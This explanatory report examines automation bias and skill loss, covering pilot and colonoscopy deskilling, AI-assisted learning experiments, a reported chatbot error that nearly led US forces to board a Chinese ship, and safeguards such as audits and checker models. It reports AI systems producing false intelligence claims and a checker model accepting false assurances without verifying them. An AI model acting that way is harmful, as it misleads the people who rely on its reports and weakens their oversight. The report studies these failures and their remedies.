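Aviation researchers have studied skill loss the longest. In 1971, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained pilots to fly on instruments, kept them from flying for four months and then tested them. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls well, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, picturing where the aircraft was and recognising abnormal situations.

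Airline pilots fly regularly but leave much of the work to computers. To see whether this erodes their skills, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 of them in a Boeing 747 simulator. Their hand flying was mostly intact, although only two ever practised with both the autopilot and the display that tells pilots how to move the controls turned off. They did worse at navigating without the flight computer. Only one pilot completed the arrival, the approach and an abandoned landing without a significant error. Seven misjudged the point at which to abandon the landing, and three descended below the minimum altitude.

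The researchers also secretly switched off the failure warnings and made one altimeter lag. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones in the cockpit. Twelve strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. An analyst with a doubtful alert could similarly sense a problem but be out of practice at tracking it down.

Pilots whose thoughts wandered more during the session made more navigation errors. Casner and colleagues suspect that these pilots had stopped following what the computer was doing on ordinary flights and lost the skill as a result. But easily distracted people may make more errors anyway. The study also had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation, so it can't show how much skill anyone had lost.

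Hand-flying skills can also fade. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), 126 randomly selected airline pilots flew an approach by hand, and those from long-haul fleets did worse. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience did, so a senior analyst's long career may protect her skills less than she expects. Long-haul pilots make only a few flights a month and also rely heavily on automation, and the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

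*Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 pilots, some current and others away from flying for up to two years. Skill at gathering and combining information seemed to decline more than skill at planning or communicating. Knowledge of how the automated systems work and interact also seemed to fade more than other knowledge, which is a problem for anyone who has to supervise those systems. These results are tentative because each group had eight pilots.

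People may not notice their own loss of skill. The Flight Safety Foundation describes a study in which 30 airline pilots believed they were still highly skilled, but flew five basic manoeuvres below the standard for an airline pilot's certificate.

### Doctors on days without the software

The best-known evidence about AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera for *adenomas*, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres introduced software that marks suspicious growths on the screen, and used it only on some days. In examinations without AI, the share of patients in whom the doctors found an adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the software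 arrived to 22.4% in the three months after.

*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had AI software, while they used it, and after they stopped. The trial counted patients with at least one growth of 5 mm or more, so its figures aren't directly comparable with the Polish ones. The Hospitalist gives the Polish figure for examinations with AI.

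| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | Without AI, later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norwegian, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norwegian, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The fall in the Polish detection rate is probably too large to be chance, but other things changed at the same time. The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the rate, and more of them were men, which would raise it. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. Workload is harder to rule out as an explanation, because the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382, as Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, pointed out in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*. The true increase was larger, because the researchers left out the first 100 examinations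 at each centre after the software arrived. Tired or hurried doctors would find fewer adenomas even if they had lost no skill.

The doctors found adenomas in fewer patients with AI than they had before it was introduced. This also raises doubts, because the software should have made up for much of the loss if they had lost only their unaided skill. The difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it is real, either something else had changed at the centres or the doctors were searching less carefully even when they used the software.

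Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of 27 years' experience could lose real skill in three months, and suggested that they might have changed their habits instead. An earlier eye-tracking study by Troya and colleagues fits this idea, because people's eyes moved less over the image when they had AI. A doctor who is used to waiting for the software's marks may search less on days without them. The effect on the patient is the same either way, but a habit might be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

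The Norwegian results suggest that any effect may be temporary. After they stopped using the software, the experienced doctors did about as well as before they had it. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors, by contrast, were still using AI on other days. But the Norwegian trial can't rule out a lasting loss. Its margin of error for experienced doctors would allow a fall from 28% to roughly 23%, close to the size of the Polish fall. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of practice between the first and last phases, which could have hidden some loss.

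*Augmentation or erosion?* classes the Polish result as a signal, its label for a finding that rests on one study or on a design open to other explanations. The Polish team also describe their study as a source of hypotheses. They add that the randomised trials showing AI's benefit may exaggerate it, if doctors in the comparison group have got worse at working without AI. In the Polish data, AI seems to add three percentage points to detection when days with it are compared with days without it in the same months, but detection with AI was three points lower than detection before the centres had it.

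### The practice newcomers miss

Experienced doctors and pilots had years of unaided practice before the software came, but a new analyst may never get that practice. Dean De Beer, co-founder of a security company, describes this problem in Security Point Break's *Balancing AI Efficiency and Human Judgment in Cybersecurity*. He writes that sorting routine alerts is repetitive and frustrating, but that juniors learn from it what normal activity looks like and when a weak signal deserves attention. De Beer offers no data, but experiments on programmers have since tested the same idea.

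In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers two short tasks using Trio, a programming library new to all of them. Half, chosen at random, had access to an AI assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not reliably faster at the tasks. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need when they check a machine's work. Shen and Tamkin think the other group learned more because they ran into more errors and had to resolve them on their own.

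The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it measured what people learned in about half an hour and can't show whether the gap would last. Participants also had instructions to work as fast as they could, which probably encouraged them to hand the work over. Recruits with time to study might learn more, but many don't have that time.

A supervisor may not notice the problem from a newcomer's output. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game. Half used an agent that edited their code, and half had a chatbot that gave only short, generic examples. The agent's users built better games but understood their own code much less well. With the agent, beginners produced code as accurate as that of stronger students but understood less of it. An agency that judged its junior analysts by their finished reports might wrongly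 think they were all learning equally well.

When the students later had to extend their games without the agent, those who had used it did slightly better because they started from better code. With that head start accounted for, they did worse, so using the agent had left them less able to change their own games.

These experiments are small, and results outside the laboratory are harder to interpret. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) examined the records of 10,419 users of a competitive programming site. Signs of using AI in place of practice were associated with slower growth in skill, except among users on the rosters of elite contests. People who were losing interest may have both practised less and used AI more, so the association doesn't prove that AI slowed them down. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues that nobody can yet tell whether AI is eroding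 learning on a large scale. The experiments that can measure learning are small, and the vast records of everyday AI use mostly show what people produce rather than what they learn.

### Learning from a good machine

Analysts can also learn from software. A junior analyst who gets an instant, accurate answer to every question may learn faster than one who waits days for a busy supervisor. Shen and Tamkin's recordings give this some support, because people who used the assistant in certain ways did well on the quiz.

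| How people used the assistant | People | Average minutes | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let it write all the code | 4 | 19.5 | 39% |
| Asked questions at first, then let it write the code | 4 | 22 | 35% |
| Kept asking it to fix or check their code | 4 | 31 | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 | 68% |
| Let it write code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 24 | 86% |

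The two people in the last row also let the machine write the code, and then worked to understand it. They took only four or five minutes longer than those who delegated everything. But people chose their own way of working, so the better learners may have been more able or more curious to begin with, and two people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

A larger experiment supports this. Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, gave 124 people logic puzzles that involved putting six objects in order. In the middle phase, some could give up a small part of their score to have an AI reveal one object's correct position. How often people asked for help did not predict how much they improved, but those who spent more of their time working alone before asking improved more. In the final phase, when nobody had help, people who had been offered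 it for a small deduction were as accurate as those who had never had it, but took longer (112 seconds a puzzle compared with 92).

In the Norwegian trial, the software raised detection among inexperienced doctors while they used it. Almost none of that gain remained after they stopped using it, once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors, some of whom did few examinations in the last phase. This suggests that seeing correct answers doesn't teach much by itself, even over many months. However, Pedersen and colleagues cite a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline, and the doctors who were already good at it improved faster. Those doctors might have improved anyway over three years.

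A junior on the tanker desk could use the software as the better learners did, by writing down her own explanation for a silent ship before she opens the software's. This works best when someone eventually finds out what the ship was doing. Otherwise, she can compare her explanation only with the software's, and she may pick up its gaps and errors along with what it gets right.

### Skills that people can afford to lose

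Some loss of skill does no harm. In a published letter, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) propose the term *skill reallocation*. They suggest that a doctor with reliable software may spend less effort spotting growths and more exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding what to do about each growth. They consider this unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the abilities doctors need when the software is missing or wrong.

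Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised adenoma detection by 8.1 percentage points. If that gain is real and the software always works, a clinic's patients would be better off with it even if doctors' unaided detection fell by six points. This argument is weaker when doctors must check the software's results. A doctor doesn't need to find the growths the software marks, but she still needs to find the ones it misses, and she may use the same skill for both.

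Shen and Tamkin tried to allow for this by leaving questions on writing code out of their quiz, partly because AI can easily correct mistakes in syntax. The quiz tested whether people could read code, find faults in it and understand the ideas behind it. The programmers with the assistant had therefore learned less of what they would need to supervise it.

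## How an unchecked machine error passes through an organisation

If an analyst misses a machine's error, a colleague may still catch it. The report usually goes to a supervisor, then to other agencies and the people who act on it, and any of them could ask where its claims came from. But in the spring of 2026, US forces had aircraft in the air before anyone traced a false claim about a ship's cargo to a chatbot.

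### The Chinese ship

During the war with Iran, an intelligence report that circulated in the US military claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the case for CNN on 18 September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) summarises CNN's account, which relied on four anonymous people who knew about the episode. An analyst at US Special Operations Command had intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest and asked a chatbot about it. The chatbot combined public information with classified signals intelligence, which comes from intercepted communications, and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which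 circulated within the military.

The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Two of the sources told CNN that armed personnel were getting ready to board it, and the other two said that military aircraft were in the air, according to The Jerusalem Post's *US nearly launches military operation over AI-generated information*. Officials examined the report more closely only shortly before the planned operation, according to Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* (2026). They discovered the chatbot's mistake and called the operation off. One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war".

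No official has publicly confirmed any of this. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific, the Hawaii headquarters the intelligence reportedly came from, did not respond to CNN. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, did not immediately respond either, according to The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026).

CNN could not determine whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system. The reported use of classified intelligence suggests it ran on a government network, but the two categories overlap. In a January memo, the Pentagon promised staff "America's world-leading AI models" at every level of classification, and a former senior official told CNN that internal tools aren't necessarily very different from commercial ones.

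It is also unclear who found the mistake. The Jerusalem Post credits a Special Operations Command analyst, while the other accounts credit officials. Keating (2026) points out in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* that CNN's story doesn't explain exactly how the analyst used AI or what led to the discovery, but still calls the case a textbook example of automation bias. That is plausible, but it depends on whether the analyst weighed the chatbot's answer against the manifest, which nobody has reported.

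No one has reported what the ship was carrying. *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in China's state-run Global Times, reports that the technology site Ars Technica blamed a "hallucinating AI". A hallucination is something a model makes up. The chatbot could instead have misread an ambiguous line in the manifest, or accurately summarised intelligence that was wrong to begin with, and each of these faults would need a different remedy.

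IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) reports that three senior Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, and the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, to ask for an investigation. They want inspectors general to have unrestricted access to the case and to find out whether the military has kept other serious AI targeting failures from the public. Their letter refers more cautiously to a "potential" hallucination.

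### How a guess becomes a finding

Suppose a ship's manifest lists vacuum pumps, which both food factories and uranium enrichment plants use. An analyst asks a chatbot what the pumps might be for, and it answers that they are consistent with enrichment. She writes in her report that the ship is probably carrying enrichment equipment. Her supervisor's summary drops "probably", and the officer who plans the boarding reads only the summary. He doesn't know that the claim began as one possible reading of one line in a manifest.

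Organisations lost track of uncertainty in this way long before chatbots. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an informant code-named Curveball told German intelligence about mobile laboratories for biological weapons. The false claim went through several American agencies and into the secretary of state's speech to the United Nations, although the Germans had not let the Americans question Curveball directly. Jacquelyn Schneider of Stanford's Hoover Institution, a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that there have always been bad intelligence officers who don't ask where their data came from. She thinks AI makes it much easier to be confident in an assessment while seeing less of what is behind it.

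In the Chinese ship case, the second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. Ynet notes that military decision-makers are used to treating a report in the standard format as reliable. This was reasonable when such a report took hours to write, because the writer had usually looked at the evidence. A chatbot can put any claim into the same format in seconds, so the format no longer shows that anyone has looked at the evidence.

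A claim gains authority when other desks repeat it. Suppose one ship in 1,000 on a route carries nuclear components, and a report of such a cargo is 20 times as likely when it is true as when it is false. One report raises the probability to about 2%. Two independent reports raise it to 29%, and three to 89%. If the second and third reports only reword the first, the probability is still 2%, but a reader who can't see that will think it is 89%. Intelligence officers call this *circular reporting*. No account suggests that it happened with the Chinese ship, but the news articles about the case all rely on CNN, so they don't independently confirm its story.

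Time pressure then discourages questions. A ship keeps moving, and an officer who asks for another hour may have to explain why it got away. Waiting looked dangerous because of the supposed cargo, but boarding a Chinese ship by mistake could have led to fighting with China. Even a slow check was therefore worth making, and the officials who finally made one probably prevented a serious incident.

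### Why a second reviewer may add little

Each person who handles a report may also assume that someone else has checked it. Suppose two reviewers read every report, one after the other, and each catches 80% of the errors in the reports she properly reviews. The first lets 20% of the errors through. If the second does her own review, she misses a fifth of those, so 4% of all errors get out. If she accepts whatever the first has passed, 20% get out, and her signature adds nothing. If she properly reviews half of the reports and waves the rest through, she catches only 40% of the errors that reach her, and 12% get out:

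errors that get out = 0.20 × (1 − 0.50 × 0.80) = 0.12

| Arrangement | Errors that get out, per 100 |
|---|---|
| One reviewer, who reviews everything | 20 |
| Two reviewers, who both review everything independently | 4 |
| Two reviewers, the second accepting what the first passed | 20 |
| Two reviewers, the second reviewing half | 12 |
| Two reviewers, each reviewing half | 36 |
| Two reviewers, who both review everything but can't see 15 of the errors | about 15 |

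In the fifth row, the first reviewer also checks less, because she knows a colleague will look at the report after her. Together, the two reviewers let more errors through than one person who knows that nobody else will check. The rates are invented, and fewer errors would get through if the second reviewer concentrated on the reports the first had skipped. But an organisation can't assume that the first reviewer will keep checking as much after a second is added. In Skitka's simulated flights, a second crew member made no measurable difference to how many wrong instructions people followed.

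Adding more reviewers is an inefficient way to reduce these errors. If the first reviewer is thorough and each later one checks half of what they receive, three later reviewers bring the errors down to 4.3 per 100, while a single thorough second reviewer brings them down to 4.

In the last row, the two reviewers are as diligent as those in the second row, and each still catches 80 errors in 100 overall, but 15 of the 100 errors leave no trace in the finished report. A false statement about a cargo can be clear and consistent with the rest of the report, and reviewers who read only the report will miss it, however many of them there are. According to Schuler, the officials in the ship case found the error after they looked at the underlying intelligence. One reviewer who checks the manifest may therefore be more useful than several who read only the report.

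### User, design and organisation

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (2024), by Lauren Kahn, Emelia Probasco and Ronnie Kinoshita of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), places the causes of over-reliance at three levels. The first is the user, including what she knows about the system and expects from it, as with drivers who think Tesla's driver assistance can do more than it can. The second is technical design, illustrated by Airbus, whose flight computers can stop a pilot from exceeding certain limits, and Boeing, which has traditionally left the pilot the final say. The third is the organisation, which decides on training, rules and how a system is normally used.

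The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS air defence systems can both track and engage aircraft and missiles with a great deal of automation, but the two services used them differently. The Army generally let its Patriot batteries run automatically. In Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down a British Tornado, which the system had classified as an enemy missile, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three airmen in total. A review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained the operators to trust the software. The Navy kept its AEGIS crews more closely involved. They adjusted the system's automatic rules to the situation and trained to judge its output for themselves.

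The comparison makes a good case that the same kind of automation can carry different risks in different organisations. It can't show how much of the difference came from training and rules, because the two systems have different jobs and such accidents are rare. Keeping people closely involved guards against one kind of error but not against many others, and AEGIS crews have made terrible mistakes too. The AEGIS cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an airliner after its crew reportedly overruled a correct identification. In December 2024 another AEGIS cruiser, the *Gettysburg*, shot down a US Navy fighter over the Red Sea, though both of the fighter's crew members survived.

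In the Chinese ship case, the public evidence is weakest at the first two levels. Nobody has reported what training the analyst had, or whether the chatbot showed which records its conclusion came from. There is more evidence about the organisation. CNN found that different parts of the military and the intelligence agencies use different tools and safety procedures, with no single standard for verifying AI output. An officer who receives a report from another command may therefore not know how it was checked, and can easily assume that it was.

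The Pentagon's principles require its AI systems to be traceable, but it has few staff to oversee those principles. Oliverio (2026), in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*, reports that Congress's auditors found the office in charge of responsible AI had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026. A fully staffed office might not have stopped this report, since nothing suggests that it would have checked individual intelligence products, but it could perhaps have written the missing standard.

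Hegseth's strategy of January 2026 aims to "eliminate bureaucratic barriers" and give AI models to the department's three million personnel. Officials argue that AI speeds up battlefield decisions and that the United States must not fall behind China. The three senators answer that the department treats rules as obstacles to adoption. They also criticise the administration for revoking National Security Memorandum 25, which had limited the government's use of AI in national security. The officials' argument is serious, but it applies only to correct intelligence, because getting a false report to a boarding party sooner doesn't help the United States compete with China.

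### Old data, machine error and over-trust

On the first day of the Iran war, an American strike hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. Many people at first blamed AI. Lyngaas's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* reports that AI tools, including Anthropic's Claude, had been sifting data and flagging possible targets for commanders. But at least three faults could lead to such a strike, and the evidence is stronger for some than for others.

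The best-supported explanation is old data. Military Times, citing CNN, reports that Central Command based the target's coordinates on Defense Intelligence Agency information that nobody had updated to show the school, according to people briefed on preliminary findings. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* adds that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. If that is right, someone in the organisation already had the correct information, but it never reached the target list. Software that processed the old record correctly would still have passed on the mistake.

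A machine error would mean that the software misread good data or invented something. There is little public evidence of that at Minab. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, Albergotti (2026) reports that former military officials and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans instead. They may well be right, although some people in that position would have reasons to defend the tools.

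The third possibility is that people trusted the target list too much to check it. *Pentagon Probes AI Role After U.S. Strike On Iranian School*, a Particle.news digest, reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, acknowledged that forces used "a variety of advanced AI tools" to help pick targets and insisted that humans approved the strike. Lawmakers have asked whether a human verified this target. Approval doesn't settle that, because someone can approve a target without comparing its record with a recent image. US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one about every 86 seconds, though planners may have had weeks beforehand to check many of them.

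Jack Shanahan, the retired general who led Maven, the Pentagon's early AI targeting project, said there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence. He also said the targeting profession had declined over two decades, and by 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. By his account, the Pentagon had lost many of its reviewers before it adopted faster software.

Keating reports that Palantir, which makes the military's current Maven system, has since changed it to re-examine the underlying intelligence before recommending a target. This could help if the system looks for newer evidence or flags old records, but if it only rereads the same record, it will reach the same answer.

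The Israeli outlet *+972 Magazine* reported in 2024 that the Israeli army used a system called Lavender to mark suspected Hamas members for bombing early in the Gaza war, and that personnel often acted as a "rubber stamp" for its choices. The magazine's sources, Israeli intelligence officers, said they might spend about 20 seconds on a target, mostly to check that it was a man, although the army knew the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

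The army denied this account, saying that it doesn't use AI to identify terrorists, that the system is only a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the dispute without the army's records. If the officers' account is correct, the check could hardly have worked. About ten of every 100 people the system marked would have been marked wrongly, and checking that targets were men would have removed only the women among them. By that account, the people in charge also knew the error rate and accepted it, so this wouldn't be the complacency that grows from a long run of good results.

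### Arrests after a face recognition match

Some of the clearest civilian cases come from police work, because an arrest creates written records and an innocent person can contest it. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family over the 2018 theft of watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. *The New York Times* published a detailed account that June.

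A state police examiner had run a blurred image from the shop's security video through face recognition software, which compared it with about 49 million photos. One of the candidates was an old driving licence photo of Williams. The examiner sent Detroit's detectives a document stating in capitals that the match was not a positive identification and not grounds for arrest. The detectives put Williams's photo in a line-up of six and showed it to a security contractor for the shop, who picked him out. She had seen the thief only in the same video.

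The police now had a software match and a witness who agreed with it, but the two were not independent. The software had searched millions of faces for one that looked like the man in the video, so anyone who compared the video with the line-up was likely to choose the same face. A wrong match could therefore lead to a wrong identification. The detectives could have got independent evidence by asking where Williams was on the day of the theft.

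The size of the database also made a false match more likely. If only one innocent face in a million looked as much like the blurred thief as Williams did, a search of 49 million photos would turn up 49 such faces. If the thief's own photo wasn't in the database, every candidate would be innocent.

Detroit's police chief at the time, James Craig, blamed sloppy investigative work. That is partly fair, since the software produced a list of possible matches and people turned one of them into a suspect. But neither the written warning nor any later step up to the arrest stopped them.

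By January 2025, *The Washington Post* had found at least eight Americans whom police wrongly arrested after a face recognition match. In most of these cases, basic steps such as checking an alibi would have cleared the suspect. Police departments rarely disclose how often they use the software, so nobody can work out how many searches lead to a wrongful arrest or help to catch the right person. Under a 2024 settlement with Williams, Detroit police may no longer arrest anyone based solely on a match or on a line-up that follows directly from one.

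## Safeguards that keep people checking, and their cost

Detroit's detectives now need extra evidence, which takes time to find. Nearly every other safeguard against over-reliance also takes time, and some lead people to reject correct answers. Whether a safeguard is worth having therefore depends on how often the machine is wrong and how much harm a missed error does.

### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

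An analyst who writes down her own judgement before she looks at the machine's answer can't anchor on it. Psychologists call this a *cognitive forcing function*, a step that makes people think as they decide. Checklists and enforced waits are other examples.

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a low-carbohydrate substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals. One step had people answer before they saw the AI's suggestion and then let them revise. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

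| Outcome | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing steps reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people given these steps still did much worse than people who had no AI. The three designs did not differ reliably, so the experiment doesn't show that having people judge first works better than making them wait or press a button.

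Accuracy over all the meals hardly changed. Judging by the averages, when the AI was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with a plain explanation and 67% with a forcing step. The forcing step raised accuracy by 19 percentage points when the AI was wrong and lowered it by about 5 when the AI was right, but the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong. If those rates held elsewhere, forcing would improve accuracy only with a machine that is wrong more than about a fifth of the time. With a machine that is 95% accurate, people would get nearly four fewer answers right in every 100. This is a rough estimate, and the 5-point loss may be partly chance. An agency might accept the loss if following a wrong alert does far more harm than rejecting a correct one.

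Participants gave their worst ratings to the designs that most reduced over-reliance. Analysts who dislike a step may find ways around it, such as typing "unsure" every time.

People who judge first can still give up a right answer. Everyone in Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft survey answered before seeing any advice, and some then switched from a right answer to a wrong one. But Mitchell and colleagues point out that recorded first judgements can be studied later. An agency could use them to count how often its analysts abandon right answers.

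The drawback is that the analyst does some of the work the tool was supposed to save. This makes little sense for a hundred routine summaries, but more for the few judgements a month that a ministry will act on, where a short note such as "probably a faulty transponder, 60%" might take her ten minutes.

### Explanations that make checking cheaper

Developers often hope that explaining a machine's answers will help people catch its errors. Many experiments have found no benefit, and in some of them explanations made people trust the machine more. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) argues that people weigh the effort of checking an answer against the ease of accepting it. If so, an explanation should help only when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

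In one experiment, participants had to say which of a maze's four exits was the real one, with help from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some saw only the AI's answer, and others also saw its route highlighted on the maze. The highlighting made no measurable difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest, which were 50 by 50 squares, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers. A wrong route always went through a wall, so people could check the answer by following the line, which was much quicker than solving the maze.

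Other people got the route in words ("left, up, right"). These directions contained the same information, but people who got them relied on wrong answers about as much as people who got no explanation. Paying 50 cents instead of one cent for each correct answer also reduced over-reliance.

In a small extra test, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. So people do reject errors they can plainly see. But if software can detect that a route crosses a wall, there is no reason to have it propose that route.

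For the tanker analyst, three paragraphs of reasoning are like the route in words, while a link that opens the port report at the sentence about the cargo is more like the highlighted line. In the earlier example, each check saved her an average of 15 seconds of her own time, so a ten-second check would be worthwhile for her, but a two-minute check wasn't.

Links lead only to the reports the model used, so an analyst who follows them won't learn about a report the model left out.

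### Planted errors

Many airports use *threat image projection*. Software inserts a picture of a weapon into the X-ray image of a real bag, and after responding, the screener sees a message that the weapon wasn't real. Screeners get immediate feedback, and managers can measure how many weapons screeners catch. The inserted images also make targets less rare. In 2007, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found in laboratory searches that short practice periods with many targets and full feedback helped people stay careful when targets became rare again.

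Mitchell and colleagues propose doing the same with AI agents by planting known errors in their output, but they have not tested this. For the tanker analyst, the error could be a wrong date or a cargo that appears in no port report. If she misses it, her employer could give her a break, different work or more training.

Planted errors are a slow way to measure one analyst's performance. At five a month, planting 20 takes four months, and if she catches 15 of them, her true catch rate could still plausibly be anywhere from 51% to 91%. Results for a whole desk are more precise and less threatening. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this kind of monitoring is workplace surveillance, which managers could reuse to rate staff. People may also learn to spot planted errors without getting better at finding real ones.

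Making true alerts seem common would take many planted items. In the vessel example, 95 of the 10,094 alerts are true. To raise the share of real or planted transfers to 10%, the agency would have to add about 1,016 planted ones, which would take 85 hours to review at five minutes each. It also has to remove every planted item before passing the work on, because any it missed would become a false report.

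### Random audits

In a random audit, someone takes a sample of finished work and checks it against the original records. The sample often has to be larger than people expect. If a share *p* of items contain an error and the auditor recognises every error she sees, then

chance of seeing at least one error in *n* items = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table shows how many items she must check for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. The hours are calculated assuming that each item takes 12 minutes and that she recognises every error.

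| Share of items with an error | Sample needed | Hours | Sample needed if she recognises only half of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 6 | 59 |
| 1% | 299 | 60 | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 599 | 5,990 |

If an auditor checks 299 summaries and finds no errors, she can be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%, provided she would have recognised any errors. To be equally confident that the rate is below 0.1%, she would have to check 2,995 and find none. A desk that produces 100 summaries a month needs three months to produce 299 and two and a half years to produce 2,995, by which time its supplier will probably have replaced the model. Desks that use the same tool for similar work could reach these numbers sooner by pooling their samples.

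Random audits are a poor way to find rare cases that a detector missed. The vessel detector missed five transfers among about 990,000 unflagged records. An auditor would have to open about 45% of those records, chosen at random, for a 95% chance of including even one of the five. Checking records where misses are more likely, such as those that scored just below the alert threshold, would work better, but that sample would not show the overall miss rate.

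An audit's most useful result is often the error rate, because people need it to decide how much to check. Lijo's AI reviewer let wrong figures through when its instructions understated that rate. Audits also don't depend on how alert the analyst was when she approved the work.

### Sending people the items that need them

An agency can also direct people's attention to the outputs most likely to be wrong. Suppose 50 of 1,000 outputs contain errors and the analyst has time to read 200. If she picks them at random, she will see about 10 errors. If the 200 outputs with the lowest confidence scores contain 60% of the errors, reading those will show her 30. The other 20 are in outputs that nobody opens, so the agency still needs audits.

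This works only if the machine's uncertainty tends to be high when it is wrong. Ibrahim and colleagues note that reliable uncertainty estimates are harder to get from language models than from earlier predictive software.

A 2026 proposal by Conklin and colleagues would also take the reviewer's workload into account. It concerns the submarine cybersecurity display whose permanent alerts lead sailors to ignore it. Software would estimate the crew's workload from data the submarine already records, so nobody would have to wear a sensor. For example, more than 15 tracked contacts, or three manoeuvres within an hour, would count as a high workload. The software would separately estimate the submarine's exposure to cyberattack, which rises when it is communicating with the outside.

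The software would show the sailor fewer low-value alerts when workload is high and more when exposure is high. It could handle an alert alone, show the sailor only the riskiest step in its reasoning, or request a full review. It could also refer the alert to a team on shore if the submarine can communicate.

The software may hide the wrong alert from a busy sailor, or he may get used to approving whatever it shows him. Conklin and colleagues therefore want the system to record every alert it handles alone and to periodically send people some alerts it doesn't need help with. They describe their central claim, that such data can predict how well people review alerts, as a hypothesis. A tanker desk could try something similar using its number of open cases, but would first have to find out whether its analysts miss more errors when that number rises.

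### A second model as checker

Having a second model check the first one's work takes little human time, but the checker can over-rely on what it reads, much as a person can. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, studied this in language models that look for security flaws in code. Such models often receive notes from a *static analyser*, a program that examines code without running it.

Liu and Gao tested eleven model configurations on 916 pairs of functions, each pair made up of a flawed version and a repaired one. Some of the notes given to the models falsely said that a missing safety check was present, and others falsely warned that a check was missing from the repaired code. The models had the code, so they could have discovered that either kind of note was wrong.

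False assurances reduced the detection of real flaws by up to 19 percentage points, and the models seem not to have verified the assurances. False alarms never significantly reduced accuracy and often raised it, because they led the models to search for the check and find it.

Instructions did not reliably fix this. Presenting the assurances as claims to verify raised accuracy by 18 points at first, but the gain disappeared on new code. Having the model test each assurance separately, then showing it which were false, worked better. On new code with false assurances, this raised one model's accuracy by 12 points, and it did no harm when the assurances were true. A second model gained about half as much, but that gain could be due to chance.

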